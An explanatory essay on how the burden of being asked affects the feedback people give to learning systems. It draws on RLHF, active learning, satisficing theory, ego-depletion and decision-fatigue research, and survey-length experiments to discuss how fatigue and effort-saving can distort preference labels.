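# How the burden of being asked shapes the feedback people give to learning systems

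## What it means for a learning system to ask, and what asking costs

Developers train or test many machine learning systems partly by asking people questions. A person might pick the better of two chatbot replies, name an object in a photograph or tell a robot whether it did its job. Each such request is called a query. Answering one usually takes a little time and attention, and that burden may affect the answer.

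The burden of being asked can vary widely. A worker in India who found jobs through Outlier, an online platform for AI training work, spent about five hours a day for around three days checking and comparing pairs of answers, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*. A household robot might instead ask someone who is putting things away at home whose cup that is and where it belongs, much as in the trial that Hu, Zuo and colleagues describe in *EgoAsk* (2026), where some participants felt interrupted. The Outlier worker answers a long run of questions with no other task to get back to, while the person at home answers a few easy ones that each interrupt something else, so if their answers get worse, they will probably do so in different ways.

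### Kinds of feedback, and who gives it

A label puts an item into a category, as when someone marks a message as about hockey or baseball. A rating scores one item by itself, say from 1 to 7. In a comparison, the person picks the better of two items or puts several in order. A correction replaces what the system did with what it should have done. For example, a teacher moves a robot's arm, or a rater rewrites a reply. Approval is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and it takes the least effort to give.

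Developers of language models rely heavily on comparisons. Lambert argues in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a 2026 lecture, that people find it far easier to judge two answers than to write a good one, and that a poem or a tone of voice has no correct answer to check against. Anthropic's early interface for its Claude models used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so a rater who saw no difference between two replies, or had not looked for one, still had to favor one. Other scales offer "about the same". Almost everyone then reduces the comparison to one chosen reply and one rejected reply for training, so a guess that took four seconds becomes the same training example as a judgment that took four minutes of reading.

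The people who answer are roughly of three kinds: paid raters, research participants and ordinary users. Rating is close to a full-time job for some. The Communications Workers of America (CWA), a trade union, surveyed data workers and found a median of 29 paid hours a week. Some of them work to an estimated time per task, and more than half of those said the estimate was often too short for accurate work. Some paid raters evaluate models instead of training them. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, Google said that its contracted quality raters help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact" its models. Fatigue could still affect the models people use, because a company that measures badly may release the wrong version.

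Research participants usually come for a session or two and know that someone is studying them, whereas ordinary users did not come to give feedback. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two replies side by side and asks which is better, and the user can ignore the question, which a paid rater mostly cannot. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010), a standard introduction to the field, gives the "spam" flag on an email and the five-star film rating as examples of labels that people provide for free. These labels are free to the company, but the user still has to stop and click.

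### Choosing what to ask

Because most labels cost money, researchers have long looked for ways to use fewer of them. In active learning, the algorithm chooses which items a person should label instead of taking them at random. The usual version starts with a few labeled items and a large pool of unlabeled ones. The developer trains a model on the labeled items, and a program searches the pool for the item the model classifies with the least certainty. A person labels that item, the developer adds it to the training set, and the cycle repeats. The idea is that labeling an easy item adds little, because the model would have classified it correctly anyway.

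Asking for labels on the examples a model is least certain about can work well. Settles gives an example with 2,000 newsgroup messages, half about baseball and half about hockey. After 30 labels, a model trained on the messages it was least certain about classified 81% correctly, compared with 73% for one trained on randomly chosen messages.

The early literature called the person an "oracle". According to Settles, researchers often assumed that there was one oracle, that it was always right, and that its labels were either free or all equally expensive. Lopes and Montesano (2014), in *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, likewise observe that this work gave "no special regard" to what the oracle was, so long as it was consistent and unbiased. The simplification was useful because, if every label costs the same, researchers can measure cost by counting queries and compare two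 methods on that count alone.

People can find a learning system's questions difficult or slow to answer. In 1992 Lang and Baum asked people to classify images of handwritten characters that an algorithm had generated, but many of the images were hybrids that contained no recognizable symbol. Later Settles and colleagues analyzed how long people took to annotate items in four data sets. In some domains the time varied considerably from item to item, and it could also depend on the annotator. A method that ignores these differences may do no better than picking items at random, because it can ask fewer questions but choose ones that take longer to answer.

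Even this corrected notion of cost counts only the minutes of labor that the buyer has to pay for. It leaves out how a long run of difficult items affects the person answering them. Settles raised this issue in 2010, listing as an open question how to deal with oracles whose quality changes over time, for instance through practice or fatigue. One existing method could estimate how reliable each annotator was and send more questions to the reliable ones, but only if their reliability stayed constant.

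Simulated oracles remain common. In the main experiments of *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), all the labels come from a program that compares two stretches of behavior and always prefers the one with the higher total reward. This is a sensible way to check an algorithm against a known truth, but it doesn't show whether a person would answer the same questions well on the three-hundredth query of the day.

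### From comparisons to a trained model

The best-known use of comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF with a team of 40 contractors to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

1. Contractors wrote examples of good replies, and the researchers trained a language model to imitate them. This set held about 13,000 prompts.
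2. Contractors ranked several of the model's replies to the same prompt. From these rankings, which covered 33,000 prompts, the researchers trained a reward model, a second model that gives any reply a score.
3. The researchers then trained the language model by trial and error to produce replies that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model of step 1. This stage used about 31,000 prompts and no new human labels.

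The raters' work therefore affects the final system through the reward model. Whatever the reward model learns from their answers, good or bad, becomes the target in step 3.

Each query in step 2 took a fair amount of work. The contractor saw a prompt with between four and nine replies, scored each reply from 1 to 7, and answered a set of yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. The interface shown by Ouyang and colleagues has eight of these questions, so nine replies would need 81 answers before the ranking began. Ranking nine replies then yields up to 36 preference labels, one for each pair except ties, which the researchers dropped. A rater who loses concentration and puts one of the nine replies in the wrong place can therefore spoil as many as eight labels.

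Raters supply choices, while the reward model has to produce scores. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the two. If r(A) is the score of reply A and r(B) the score of reply B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that raters will choose A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. The prediction is 50% when the scores are equal and about 95% when A leads by three points. Adding ten points to every reply's score would not change these predictions, because they depend only on the difference between scores. Training starts from the recorded choices and adjusts the scores to make those choices as probable as possible.

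The basic formula treats all raters alike at all times. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the statistics behind the method, describe a common extension that multiplies the score difference by a number representing each rater's reliability. Researchers who study choice call this number *scale*, or *choice consistency*. A rater with a multiplier of 0.5 would choose the better reply in the example above only 62% of the time. Simple versions keep each rater's number fixed, though fatigue would presumably lower it during a session. The multiplier can represent answers that get noisier, but not a rater who, after three hours, starts to favor whichever reply is on the left.

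Active learning makes this more pressing because it can steer raters toward hard pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the statistical information in a comparison depends partly on p(1 − p), where p is the probability that A wins. This is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.045 when the scores differ by three points, so, other things being equal, the even match provides more than five times as much information. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) bases its method on this intuition and seeks out near-ties as the most ambiguous pairs. The calculation assumes that raters are equally reliable on every pair, but near-ties give them the least basis for choosing. Careless answers on these pairs are also hard for a checker to spot, since either choice looks reasonable.

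### What burden is

Burden here means everything that being asked costs a person: time, effort, interruption and unpleasantness. Several narrower ideas often get mixed up with it.

Fatigue is a decline in effort or accuracy caused by earlier work, whether in the same session or over a longer period. An interruption is a query that arrives while the person is busy with something else, and part of the burden is finding one's place again afterwards. Annoyance is irritation at being asked, and it can come with the first query, before the person is tired. Habituation is a weakening response to a prompt the person has seen many times, as when a user closes a pop-up without reading it. It requires neither tiredness nor irritation. Telling these apart helps in choosing a remedy. A break should help a tired rater but do less for a habituated one, who may need a prompt that looks different. Someone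 who minds being interrupted may only need the question to come later.

Survey researchers have worried about burden since the 1920s, and most of the vocabulary comes from them. Yan and Williams (2022), in *Response Burden*, trace the most influential account to Norman Bradburn, who in 1977 named four factors: the length of the interview, the effort it takes, how often people are interviewed, and the stress they feel. An observer can measure the first three, but stress is part of the respondent's experience. Bradburn thought burden depended on both the task and how the respondent saw it, and that people would tolerate more of it if they thought the survey was important.

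Bradburn's four factors apply quite well to raters. Five hours of comparisons is long, and it takes effort to read two long answers closely enough to find the error in one of them. The stress can be serious. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes a Guardian report in which Sawyer, a rater for Google's AI products, linked anxiety and panic attacks to the pressure of doing dozens of tasks a day at ten minutes each, some with distressing content. The robot's question about the cup is low on every factor except perhaps frequency. Its main burden is interruption, which Bradburn's list leaves out, presumably because a person who sits down for an interview has set the time aside.

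The burden an observer measures can differ from the burden a person feels. Yan and Williams cite a four-week study of app use by Read (2019), in which the number of app uses and the time they took bore little relation to how participants felt about the task. This evidence is limited because Read gauged those feelings by such things as interest in the survey and willingness to take part, whereas Yan and Williams say that felt burden can be measured only by asking people directly how burdened they are. Still, the result is a reason not to infer felt burden from time alone.

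Ouyang and colleagues surveyed their contractors about the work. Of the 19 who answered, six agreed that the task was repetitive, seven disagreed, and none disagreed that it was enjoyable. This is some evidence that careful researchers can make rating tolerable. But the survey was voluntary, so the most worn-out contractors may have skipped it, and even contractors who enjoy the work may rank less carefully by the end of the day.

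Yan and Williams also separate burden by when it affects people. People who expect a survey to be a chore may refuse it. Those already answering may quit, skip questions or satisfice, which means giving an acceptable answer instead of working out the best one. Those who remember a bad experience may not come back for the next round. Refusing and quitting leave a developer with fewer answers, while satisficing makes the answers worse without reducing their number.

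Burden may only reduce the number of answers, or it may also change their content. If it only reduces the number, and the missing answers would have resembled the rest, a developer can ask more people. Collecting more labels also helps with random mistakes, which tend to average out. But if tired raters come to favor longer replies, or annoyed users respond only when something has gone badly wrong, collecting more answers in the same way would repeat the bias, and step 3 of RLHF would train the language model toward it.

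## Five ways being asked can change an answer

The most widely used theory of careless answers comes from survey research. In 1987 Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin applied Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, or settling for an acceptable answer, to people filling in questionnaires. Krosnick extended the idea in 1991 to explain when respondents satisfice and what their answers look like when they do.

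### Krosnick's account of satisficing

Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, divided the work of answering carefully into four steps. The respondent interprets the question, retrieves relevant beliefs and feelings, combines them into a judgment, and picks a response to match. For example, a rater comparing two replies to a medical question decides what "more helpful" means, reads both replies and recalls something about the illness, weighs a factual slip in one against a cold tone in the other, and clicks a point on the scale.

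*Satisficing in Surveys* (Roberts, Gilbert and colleagues, 2019), a review of the field, describes Krosnick's distinction between two ways of saving effort. In weak satisficing, people go through all four steps but less thoroughly, taking the first acceptable option or agreeing with whatever statement is in front of them. In strong satisficing, they skip steps and endorse the status quo, give every item the same rating, say "don't know", or pick at random. A rater who skims both replies and settles for the first decent one is satisficing weakly, and one who clicks the left-hand reply without reading is satisficing strongly, though their labels look the same in the data set.

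Three things make satisficing more likely: a difficult task, low ability and low motivation. Krosnick combined them in a formula, where the a's are weights:

likelihood of satisficing = (a₁ × difficulty) / (a₂ × ability × a₃ × motivation)

This is better read as a claim about how the causes combine than as a literal probability, since nothing stops it from going above 1. Krosnick thought their effects probably multiply, though he allowed that they might add up. If they multiply, halving a rater's motivation doubles the risk of satisficing, perhaps from 5% to 10% on an easy pair and from 20% to 40% on a hard one. Tiredness would then do the most damage on hard pairs, which active learning tends to select.

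Roberts and colleagues found 141 articles from 1987 to 2015 that used satisficing theory to evaluate survey data, and describe the findings as mixed. Part of the difficulty is that researchers can seldom observe satisficing directly, so they count suspicious answers as a proxy. But a rater who picks the left-hand reply 60 times in 100 may have been lazy, or may have seen better replies on the left. To tell these apart, researchers have to work out how each kind of corner-cutting would affect the answers.

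### What burden could do to one comparison

In the Bradley–Terry model, F(d) is the probability that a rater picks reply A over reply B when A is worth d points more to them. If A is worth one point more to a fresh, attentive rater, they pick it with probability F(1), or 73%. The burden of being asked could change that figure in at least five ways.

The simplest is noisier choice. Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in *Not bored yet*, use the standard formula from research on repeated choices:

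utility = scale × value + error

The rater picks the option with the higher utility. Scale is the same multiplier that Liu and colleagues attach to each rater, except that here it can change during a session. If it drops from 1 to 0.5, A's chance of winning falls from 73% to F(0.5), or 62%. The rater still thinks A is the better reply but picks it less often. Close calls are affected most, while a reply that leads by six points would still win 95% of the time. In data, noisier choice would pull every pair toward 50%, regardless of which reply came first or was longer.

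Machine learning researchers already use this kind of noise, though usually without accounting for time. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes simulated raters whose chance of a correct label follows the same formula, with a multiplier that ranges from zero (pure guessing) to infinity (perfect labels). According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), other methods have varied the multiplier with a rater's expertise or the type of feedback, but treat it as a property of the overall scenario rather than of the particular answer.

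Shortcuts have a different formula. With probability q the rater applies a simple rule, such as taking the first reply, the longer one, or the same side as last time, and otherwise compares the replies properly:

P(A wins) = (1 − q) × F(1) + q × (1 if the rule picks A, 0 if it picks B)

If raters pick whichever reply comes first in 20% of their answers, reply A wins 78% of the time when it comes first and 58% when it comes second. Randomizing the order brings the average to 68%. This removes the unfair advantage but leaves extra noise, because one answer in five still contains no information about the replies. Randomizing also doesn't correct for a rater who picks the longer reply, since changing a reply's position doesn't change its length.

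Very easy pairs can help distinguish shortcuts from noisier choice. With a six-point lead, the rater with half the normal scale still gets 95% right. The rater who takes the first reply a fifth of the time picks A at most 80% of the time when A comes second, however good A is. Repeating the last answer would produce longer runs of the same side than expected by chance.

Follow-up avoidance depends on what happens after the click. Suppose a project requires raters to check every source in the reply they choose, and A cites five sources while B cites none. A rater who knows this may weigh accuracy against the extra work:

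P(A wins) = F(scale × difference in value − difference in follow-up work)

Here the work is measured in the same units as value. If having to check A's sources counts as half a point against it, A wins 62% of the time, the same share as if the scale were cut in half. The developer can tell the two explanations apart by making B the reply with sources to check. Avoidance would then raise A's share to 82%, whereas a lower scale would keep it at 62%. Avoidance should also grow as raters learn which answers bring more work, and survey researchers have tested for it by varying when respondents can learn this.

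Selective nonresponse leaves the judgment alone and changes which judgments reach the developer. Let p be the share of people who prefer A, and let r(A) and r(B) be the chances that someone who prefers A, or B, bothers to answer. Then

recorded share for A = p × r(A) / (p × r(A) + (1 − p) × r(B))

If people who prefer A and people who prefer B answer at the same rate, the recorded share preferring A stays at 73%, even if hardly anyone answers. If those who prefer B are twice as likely to answer, the share drops to 58%. This could happen because A is the usual kind of reply and only the dissatisfied speak up. A developer can't detect the difference in response rates from the recorded answers alone, and would need to follow up with a random sample of the people who didn't answer, or make answering easier for some users and see whether their preferences differ. The problem arises mainly with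 ordinary users, though paid raters who can skip a pair may cause it too.

A changed standard is harder to classify because the rater's liking changes. Suppose A is more thorough and B is shorter. A fresh rater might give A two points for thoroughness and take off one for length, which leaves the one-point lead. After four hours, the same rater might take off two and a half for length, putting A half a point behind, so that it wins only 38% of the time. A lower scale can't cause this, because it can bring A down to 50% but no further. To look for such changes, Hess and colleagues estimate separate weights for each task in the sequence. A changed standard alters the ratio between the weights, whereas a lower scale shrinks them all by the same factor.

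*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that a rater's state during annotation systematically distorts preference labels, and that the distortion persists through reward modeling. It presents this as an extension of research on stable differences between raters. Whether a changed standard is a mistake depends on what the developer is trying to measure. Tired people who ask a chatbot something late in the evening may want the short reply. But a developer who wants to know what people prefer after careful reading would get the wrong answer from a tired rater, and the rater's consistency would make the error harder to notice.

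Noise and shortcuts may have a common cause. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, work out what people should do when finding out about their options is costly. For two options their result is

P(A wins) = exp((v(A) + α(A))/λ) / [exp((v(A) + α(A))/λ) + exp((v(B) + α(B))/λ)]

where v is an option's true value, λ is the cost of information, and α reflects how good the option looked beforehand. If A and B looked equally promising, the α's cancel and this becomes the noisy-choice formula with scale 1/λ. Doubling the cost of thinking from 1 to 2 gives the 62% above. If one option looked better in advance, a higher λ makes the choice depend less on true value and more on that first impression. So a rater who has learned that longer replies usually win would, when reading becomes an effort, lean more on length. On this account the shortcut is a sensible response to the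 cost of reading, and it should become more common just as choices become noisier.

### Practice as the rival explanation

Repeated questions might also make answers better. New raters have to learn the guidelines, the interface and the usual ways replies go wrong. In the noisy-choice formula, this learning would raise the scale. If the scale doubled from 1 to 2, raters would choose A 88% of the time instead of 73%. Hess and colleagues treat learning and fatigue as pushing the scale in opposite directions, and they found no clear downward trend in any of their data sets.

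People may also discover their true preferences as they go along, a suggestion Hess and colleagues cite from Plott (1996). They also describe research by Bateman and colleagues, who repeatedly asked people how much they would pay for unfamiliar goods. At first, the format of the question affected the valuations, and the prices people saw pulled their answers up or down, but both effects disappeared after several rounds. This kind of learning could change the weights as well as the scale, so a change in standard over a session isn't necessarily a sign of burden. Hess and colleagues point out that even a rater who narrows down to a few features could be either learning what matters or saving effort.

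To separate learning from fatigue, a study first needs to randomize the order of tasks. An active learning system may present closer and closer pairs as its model improves. Accuracy would then fall during the session even if the rater never tired, because the later questions were harder. When each rater gets the pairs in a different random order, the same pair comes early for some and late for others, so the difference in their answers can't come from the pair. Hess and colleagues used data sets with random task order and doubted that most earlier research on fatigue had it.

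A study can also check each rater's consistency by showing some pairs twice early in the session and others twice near the end. If errors are independent, a rater who picks A 73% of the time will give the same answer twice 61% of the time. If accuracy falls to 62%, repeat consistency falls to 53%. Practice should raise consistency instead. The study would need roughly 650 repeated pairs in each part of the session for an 80% chance of detecting a drop as small as 61% to 53%. Raters who remember their earlier answer would inflate consistency, so the two showings should be some way apart.

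Consistency can mislead, though, because a rater who always picks the longer reply is consistent, and so is one whose standard changed an hour ago and has stayed the same since. Swapping the positions of the two replies when they are shown again reveals a habit of picking the one on the left, but not a habit of picking the longer one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, therefore list several diagnostics for RLHF data, including repeated items to find answers with no real opinion behind them and randomized presentation to find satisficing.

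Learning and fatigue can also occur together and cancel out, so that accuracy stays flat as if neither had an effect. A break in the middle of the session could help separate them. Rest should undo fatigue but leave most of what the rater has learned, so a jump in accuracy after the break would point to fatigue that learning had offset. The jump could also come from relieved boredom, which Hess and colleagues consider impossible to distinguish from fatigue in practice.

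### Whether effort runs out or willingness does

Psychologists disagree about why hard mental work would make later answers worse. The work may use up some limited resource, or tired people may still be able to do the task properly but no longer think it worth the effort. The first explanation suggests that only rest would restore the accuracy of a company's raters, while the second suggests that better pay or a more interesting task might.

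The resource view became famous as "ego depletion". In 1998, Baumeister and colleagues proposed that self-control, the ability to override an impulse or habit, draws on a limited supply, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. A 2010 meta-analysis estimated the effect at d = 0.62, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations between two groups. But in 2016, Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues reported in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* that their results were consistent with no effect for the procedure they used, as Discover recounted. Baumeister and Vohs called the project a "misguided effort", and critics objected that its methods were unusual for the field.

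Vohs then helped lead a replication designed to meet that objection. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021) used tasks proposed by experts on depletion and tested 3,531 people in 36 laboratories. In one version, participants crossed out the letter "e" in a text, following instructions that differed between groups, and the researchers then timed how long they persisted at impossible puzzles. In the other, they wrote a story, with or without difficult restrictions, and then answered questions that required careful estimates. The planned analysis found no statistically significant effect (d = 0.06), and the data were four times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one of about the expected size.

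The planned analysis excluded 30% of participants, most often because they made too many errors in crossing out letters, were not native speakers of the laboratory's language or used their phones during the study. But an unplanned analysis of all participants showed a small but significant effect of 0.08. The effect also seemed larger among people who reported more fatigue, which fits the idea that a few minutes of crossing out letters didn't tire most people enough to matter.

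Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, tested this with a much longer first task. The 2,078 participants, in 14 samples, spent 30 to 40 minutes on a demanding task in which they had to resist looking toward a signal, then did a second task in which they had to respond to some signals and hold back on others. This time the effect was 0.31 to 0.35, with almost no variation between samples. But *Ego Does Not Deplete over Time*, an online experiment, found that depletion did not grow the longer people worked on a demanding task. So the length of the first task may not be the whole explanation.

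Inzlicht, in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, accepts the finding of Dang and colleagues but doesn't think it rescues the original theory. Inzlicht argues that long effort produces ordinary fatigue, which makes people less willing to try but not unable to, and that the many older experiments with brief tasks remain unreliable. Defenders of depletion are more confident. *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024) says that the effect's replicability "has now been well established" and that the alternative explanations have largely failed. But it also says that the theory now emphasizes conserving the resource instead of exhausting it.

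That revision brings the two sides closer than their tone suggests. Someone who is saving a resource can still use it when the task is important enough, so both views now predict that tired people hold back effort and that incentives can bring some of it back. They might still differ on whether a well-paid rater in the sixth hour could fully match a fresh one. For preference labeling, the main practical lesson is that duration matters. A few minutes of hard questions probably won't do much, but half an hour can have a measurable effect, at least on tasks that require people to suppress a response. None of these experiments measured judging replies, which is a different kind of work.

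### Decision fatigue at work

"Decision fatigue" is the claim that making many decisions in a row leads people to choose whatever takes less effort. Deciding repeatedly is closer to what raters do all day, and much of the evidence comes from real workplaces. The best-known study found that judges were much more likely to grant parole in the morning or after a food break, although critics have argued that the effect was overestimated. *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019) looked for a similar pattern in about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses on a Scottish medical helpline. The theory was that nurses who had worked longer since their last break would more often take the safe option of referring the patient to someone else that day.

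In most such research, the cases may change along with the decision maker. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, avoided this problem by studying a Swedish telephone advice line. In the early afternoon, nurses at the end of a morning shift and nurses who had just arrived took calls from the same queue. The morning nurses had worked 6.5 hours on average and handled about 26 calls, compared with 0.6 hours and four calls for the others. The researchers also compared busy runs of calls just before and just after a break. They fixed their hypotheses and methods before accessing the data, which covered 231,076 calls to 174 nurses.

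Andersson and colleagues derived their predictions from Matějka and McKay's model. If fatigue makes information harder to obtain, tired nurses should more often assign the urgency rating they usually give to that type of call. Andersson and colleagues also expected higher urgency ratings overall, because a higher rating is the safer choice when a nurse does not want to investigate further. Neither happened to any meaningful degree. The odds of choosing the usual rating were 7% higher among the morning nurses, with a plausible range from 6% lower to 20% higher, and their urgency ratings were only 0.05 standard deviations higher. Before breaks, both measures fell slightly, contrary to the predictions. In all four tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect.

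The same data would have looked like good evidence for decision fatigue if the researchers had plotted them only by time of day. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls around 8 a.m. and 19.3% around 6 p.m. Andersson and colleagues think the rise is probably because different patients call at different hours, for instance when local clinics have closed. Their objection also applies to some of the evidence Inzlicht relies on, such as the finding that doctors prescribe more unnecessary antibiotics late in the day.

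This is the strongest test of decision fatigue described here, and it is a reason not to assume that six hours of judgments must produce shortcuts. The result applies only partly to raters. The nurses had a patient on the line and software that guided them through the symptoms, while a rater comparing chatbot replies may have less at stake and less help. Andersson and colleagues also didn't ask the nurses how tired they felt. They measured which ratings the nurses chose, not whether those ratings were right, so they could have missed a modest increase in random mistakes.

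## Survey experiments: long questionnaires, follow-up questions and daily prompts

The Swedish nurses' shifts determined how long each had been working, but survey researchers can decide at random who gets a longer questionnaire, more follow-up questions or nine prompts a day instead of three. Unlike raters, most survey respondents answer questions about themselves, follow no guidelines and earn little. Like raters, though, they work through long runs of similar questions, and raters could just as easily use some of the same ways to save effort.

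### Longer questionnaires

Galesic and Bosnjak (2009) invited people in Croatia to take a web survey and told them it would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes. As Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues (2025) recount in *Surely Shorter is Better?*, 75% of people started the 10-minute survey, compared with 65% for 20 minutes and 62% for 30. Answers late in the questionnaire were also faster, shorter and more uniform than those near the beginning. Speed alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because people also get faster with practice. Practice less easily explains the shorter answers and more similar ratings.

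*Data Quality in Telephone Surveys and the Effect of Questionnaire Length* (Roberts, Eva and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment on the length of telephone interviews in Germany, Hungary, Poland and Switzerland. The researchers randomly assigned people to an interview of 60, 45 or 30 minutes, and asked the 30-minute group to do a second half-hour, either straight away or on another day. All the groups answered the same 46 questions about wellbeing, which came after 141 other questions in the 60-minute interview and 86 in the 45-minute one. For people who did the second half-hour on another day, they came after only 36 others in that sitting.

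On scales with labels only at the ends, the 422 people in the longest interview chose the last point for 19% of items and the first for 14%, compared with 15% and 10% among the 266 people who had answered only 36 questions. The 36-question group chose the midpoint more often, for 28% of items against 23%. After the researchers adjusted for country, age, health and other differences, gaps of three to four percentage points remained. Length made no clear difference to how often people agreed with whatever the interviewer read out or gave a whole set of items the same rating, which are two other supposed signs of satisficing.

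Random assignment only partly protects this comparison, because people heard how long the interview would take before they agreed to it, and those in the short group had to be willing to come back. The short group was about three years older on average, and 53% of them reported good health, compared with 67% of those in the longest interview. They had also talked to an interviewer before, which Roberts and colleagues think may have made them more polite and therefore more moderate in their answers. If tiredness does push people toward the ends of a scale, tired raters giving graded preferences would click "much better" more often, and developers who give strong preferences extra weight would be giving more weight to tired raters' answers.

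In 2021, Hanson and colleagues ran a larger experiment in Austria and found a much smaller effect. They wrote to 4,000 randomly chosen households and asked one adult in each to fill in the European Social Survey, online or on paper. Half received the full version, which had 274 questions, and were told it would take 50 minutes. The others received 182 questions and were told 35 minutes. Both versions took about ten minutes longer than announced. The response rate was 38% for the shorter version and 34% for the longer one.

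Among people who responded, the two versions produced data of nearly the same quality. Of the 121 questions that both versions included, people skipped an average of 3.4 in the long version and 3.2 in the short one. The amount that people varied their ratings across 21 items near the end differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation between the groups. Answers to two statements about gay people that should attract opposite responses correlated about as strongly in one version as in the other. The share willing to take part in further research was also almost identical, at 57% and 58%.

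The results of the Austrian and telephone experiments differ less than their conclusions do. Neither experiment found that a longer questionnaire made people rate a set of items more uniformly or leave significantly more questions unanswered. In the telephone interviews, answers shifted toward end points and toward the first or last option, but Hanson and colleagues did not measure either shift.

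The comparisons also differ in what they could detect. Galesic and Bosnjak compared early answers with late ones, whereas the Austrian experiment compared a long questionnaire with a longer one. If people start putting in less effort within the first half-hour, respondents in both Austrian groups would have done so, and the comparison would not show it. The Austrians could read at their own pace and take breaks, while people on the telephone had to remember the options as an interviewer read them out. The Austrian households also received €5 in advance and a voucher for €10 or €25 afterward, and the survey carried a research institute's name, so those who took part may have been unusually willing to make an effort.

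Like the Austrians, most raters read on a screen and get paid. But a target time per task makes them somewhat less free to pause, and a working day of comparisons lasts far longer than either questionnaire. The results are more directly useful to a developer who wants feedback from ordinary users, because the clearest effect of length is on who takes part. Hanson and colleagues cite an experiment by Marcus and colleagues in which 31% of people responded to a 91-item web survey, but only 19% responded to one with 359 items. Splitting a survey into parts doesn't necessarily solve this. When Peytchev and colleagues divided a 30-minute survey into two 15-minute parts, fewer people responded than to the undivided version.

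### How burdensome a survey feels

Experiments like Galesic and Bosnjak's can't separate the effect of the number of questions from the effect of what people expect, because the announced length usually matches the real one. Researchers separated the two in an online experiment for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They gave 488 people either 24 or 42 questions and told everyone at the start that the survey would take about five minutes. After the first six questions, a third of the participants read that their answers had qualified them for the long version and that, unfortunately, they would have to answer questions that others did not. Another third read that they had the short version, and the rest read nothing. The messages did not depend on how many questions were left.

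People told they had the long version of the survey rated it as more burdensome than people told they had the short one, regardless of which version they actually had. Having more questions also raised the ratings, but the time each person spent was unrelated to their rating. The differences were small, and the average rating fell between "not at all" and "slightly" burdensome. The survey took about three minutes on average.

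About 10% of people who saw the unwelcome message quit immediately and gave up their 75-cent payment. Those who stayed finished about 40 seconds sooner, on average, than people who had read no message. The researchers found no increase in implausibly fast answering or in giving the same answer throughout, so hurrying may not have made the answers worse. Raters may also quit or hurry if they learn halfway through a batch that it is longer than they thought.

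The same researchers asked 386 people what makes a survey burdensome. From a list of 14 characteristics, 82% chose "tedious" and 81% "long", but only about half chose "difficult". When people explained burden in their own words, they mentioned poor value for their effort as often as length. The researchers concluded that repetition, disorganization and a sense of pointlessness are central to how respondents understand burden.

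Preference labeling is repetitive by design, and a rater who can't tell what a label is for may well find it pointless. The list also suggests that a task can be burdensome without being difficult. Active learning selects near-ties, which are hard to answer well, but a long run of obvious pairs might feel worse. A developer who wanted to reduce errors and felt burden would then have to watch for both hard comparisons and tedious ones.

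### Saying no to avoid more questions

Respondents can also save effort by giving false answers to avoid follow-up questions, which Tourangeau, Kreuter and Eckman call motivated misreporting in a chapter of *Survey Measurements* (Engel, 2015). The true answer may be harmless, unlike when people hide something embarrassing, such as drug use.

Researchers study this with filter questions, which find out whether further questions apply to someone. Suppose an interviewer is asking about clothes that people bought in the past few months. In what researchers call the *interleafed* format, follow-up questions come right after each filter, which gives the respondent a chance to learn how the interview works:

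1. The interviewer asks whether the respondent bought a coat. They did and say so, and then have to explain what it cost, where they bought it and whom it was for.
2. The interviewer asks about shoes. The respondent says yes again, and the same three questions follow.
3. When the interviewer asks about shirts, the respondent can guess what a yes will bring. If they bought a shirt, they can save themselves three questions by saying no.

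In the *grouped* format, the interviewer asks all the filter questions first, about coats, shoes, shirts and so on, then goes back for the details. Respondents learn that a yes leads to more questions only when it is too late to change their answers. If this learning explains the difference between the two formats, they should produce similar answers to the first filter question and increasingly different answers to later ones.

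Experiments with questions about mental health had found this pattern, with fewer yeses to later filters in the interleafed format, but people might have been avoiding painful subjects rather than extra work. *The effects of asking filter questions in interleafed versus grouped format* (2011) reports that the format still generally affected answers in an experiment with mostly nonsensitive topics. The difference grew as the number of filters increased, and it was larger when the follow-up questions were harder. Both results fit the idea that people learn that a yes leads to follow-up questions, and avoid saying yes more when those questions take more work.

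These results don't show which format produces more accurate answers. Someone answering a quick series of yes-or-no questions may fall into saying yes, which survey researchers call acquiescence, so the extra yeses in the grouped format could be false. Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the mechanisms of misreporting to filter questions in surveys*, tested this by comparing answers to a telephone survey with high-quality administrative records. If respondents were avoiding follow-ups, the records should contradict many of the noes in the interleafed format, whereas acquiescence should produce false yeses in the grouped format.

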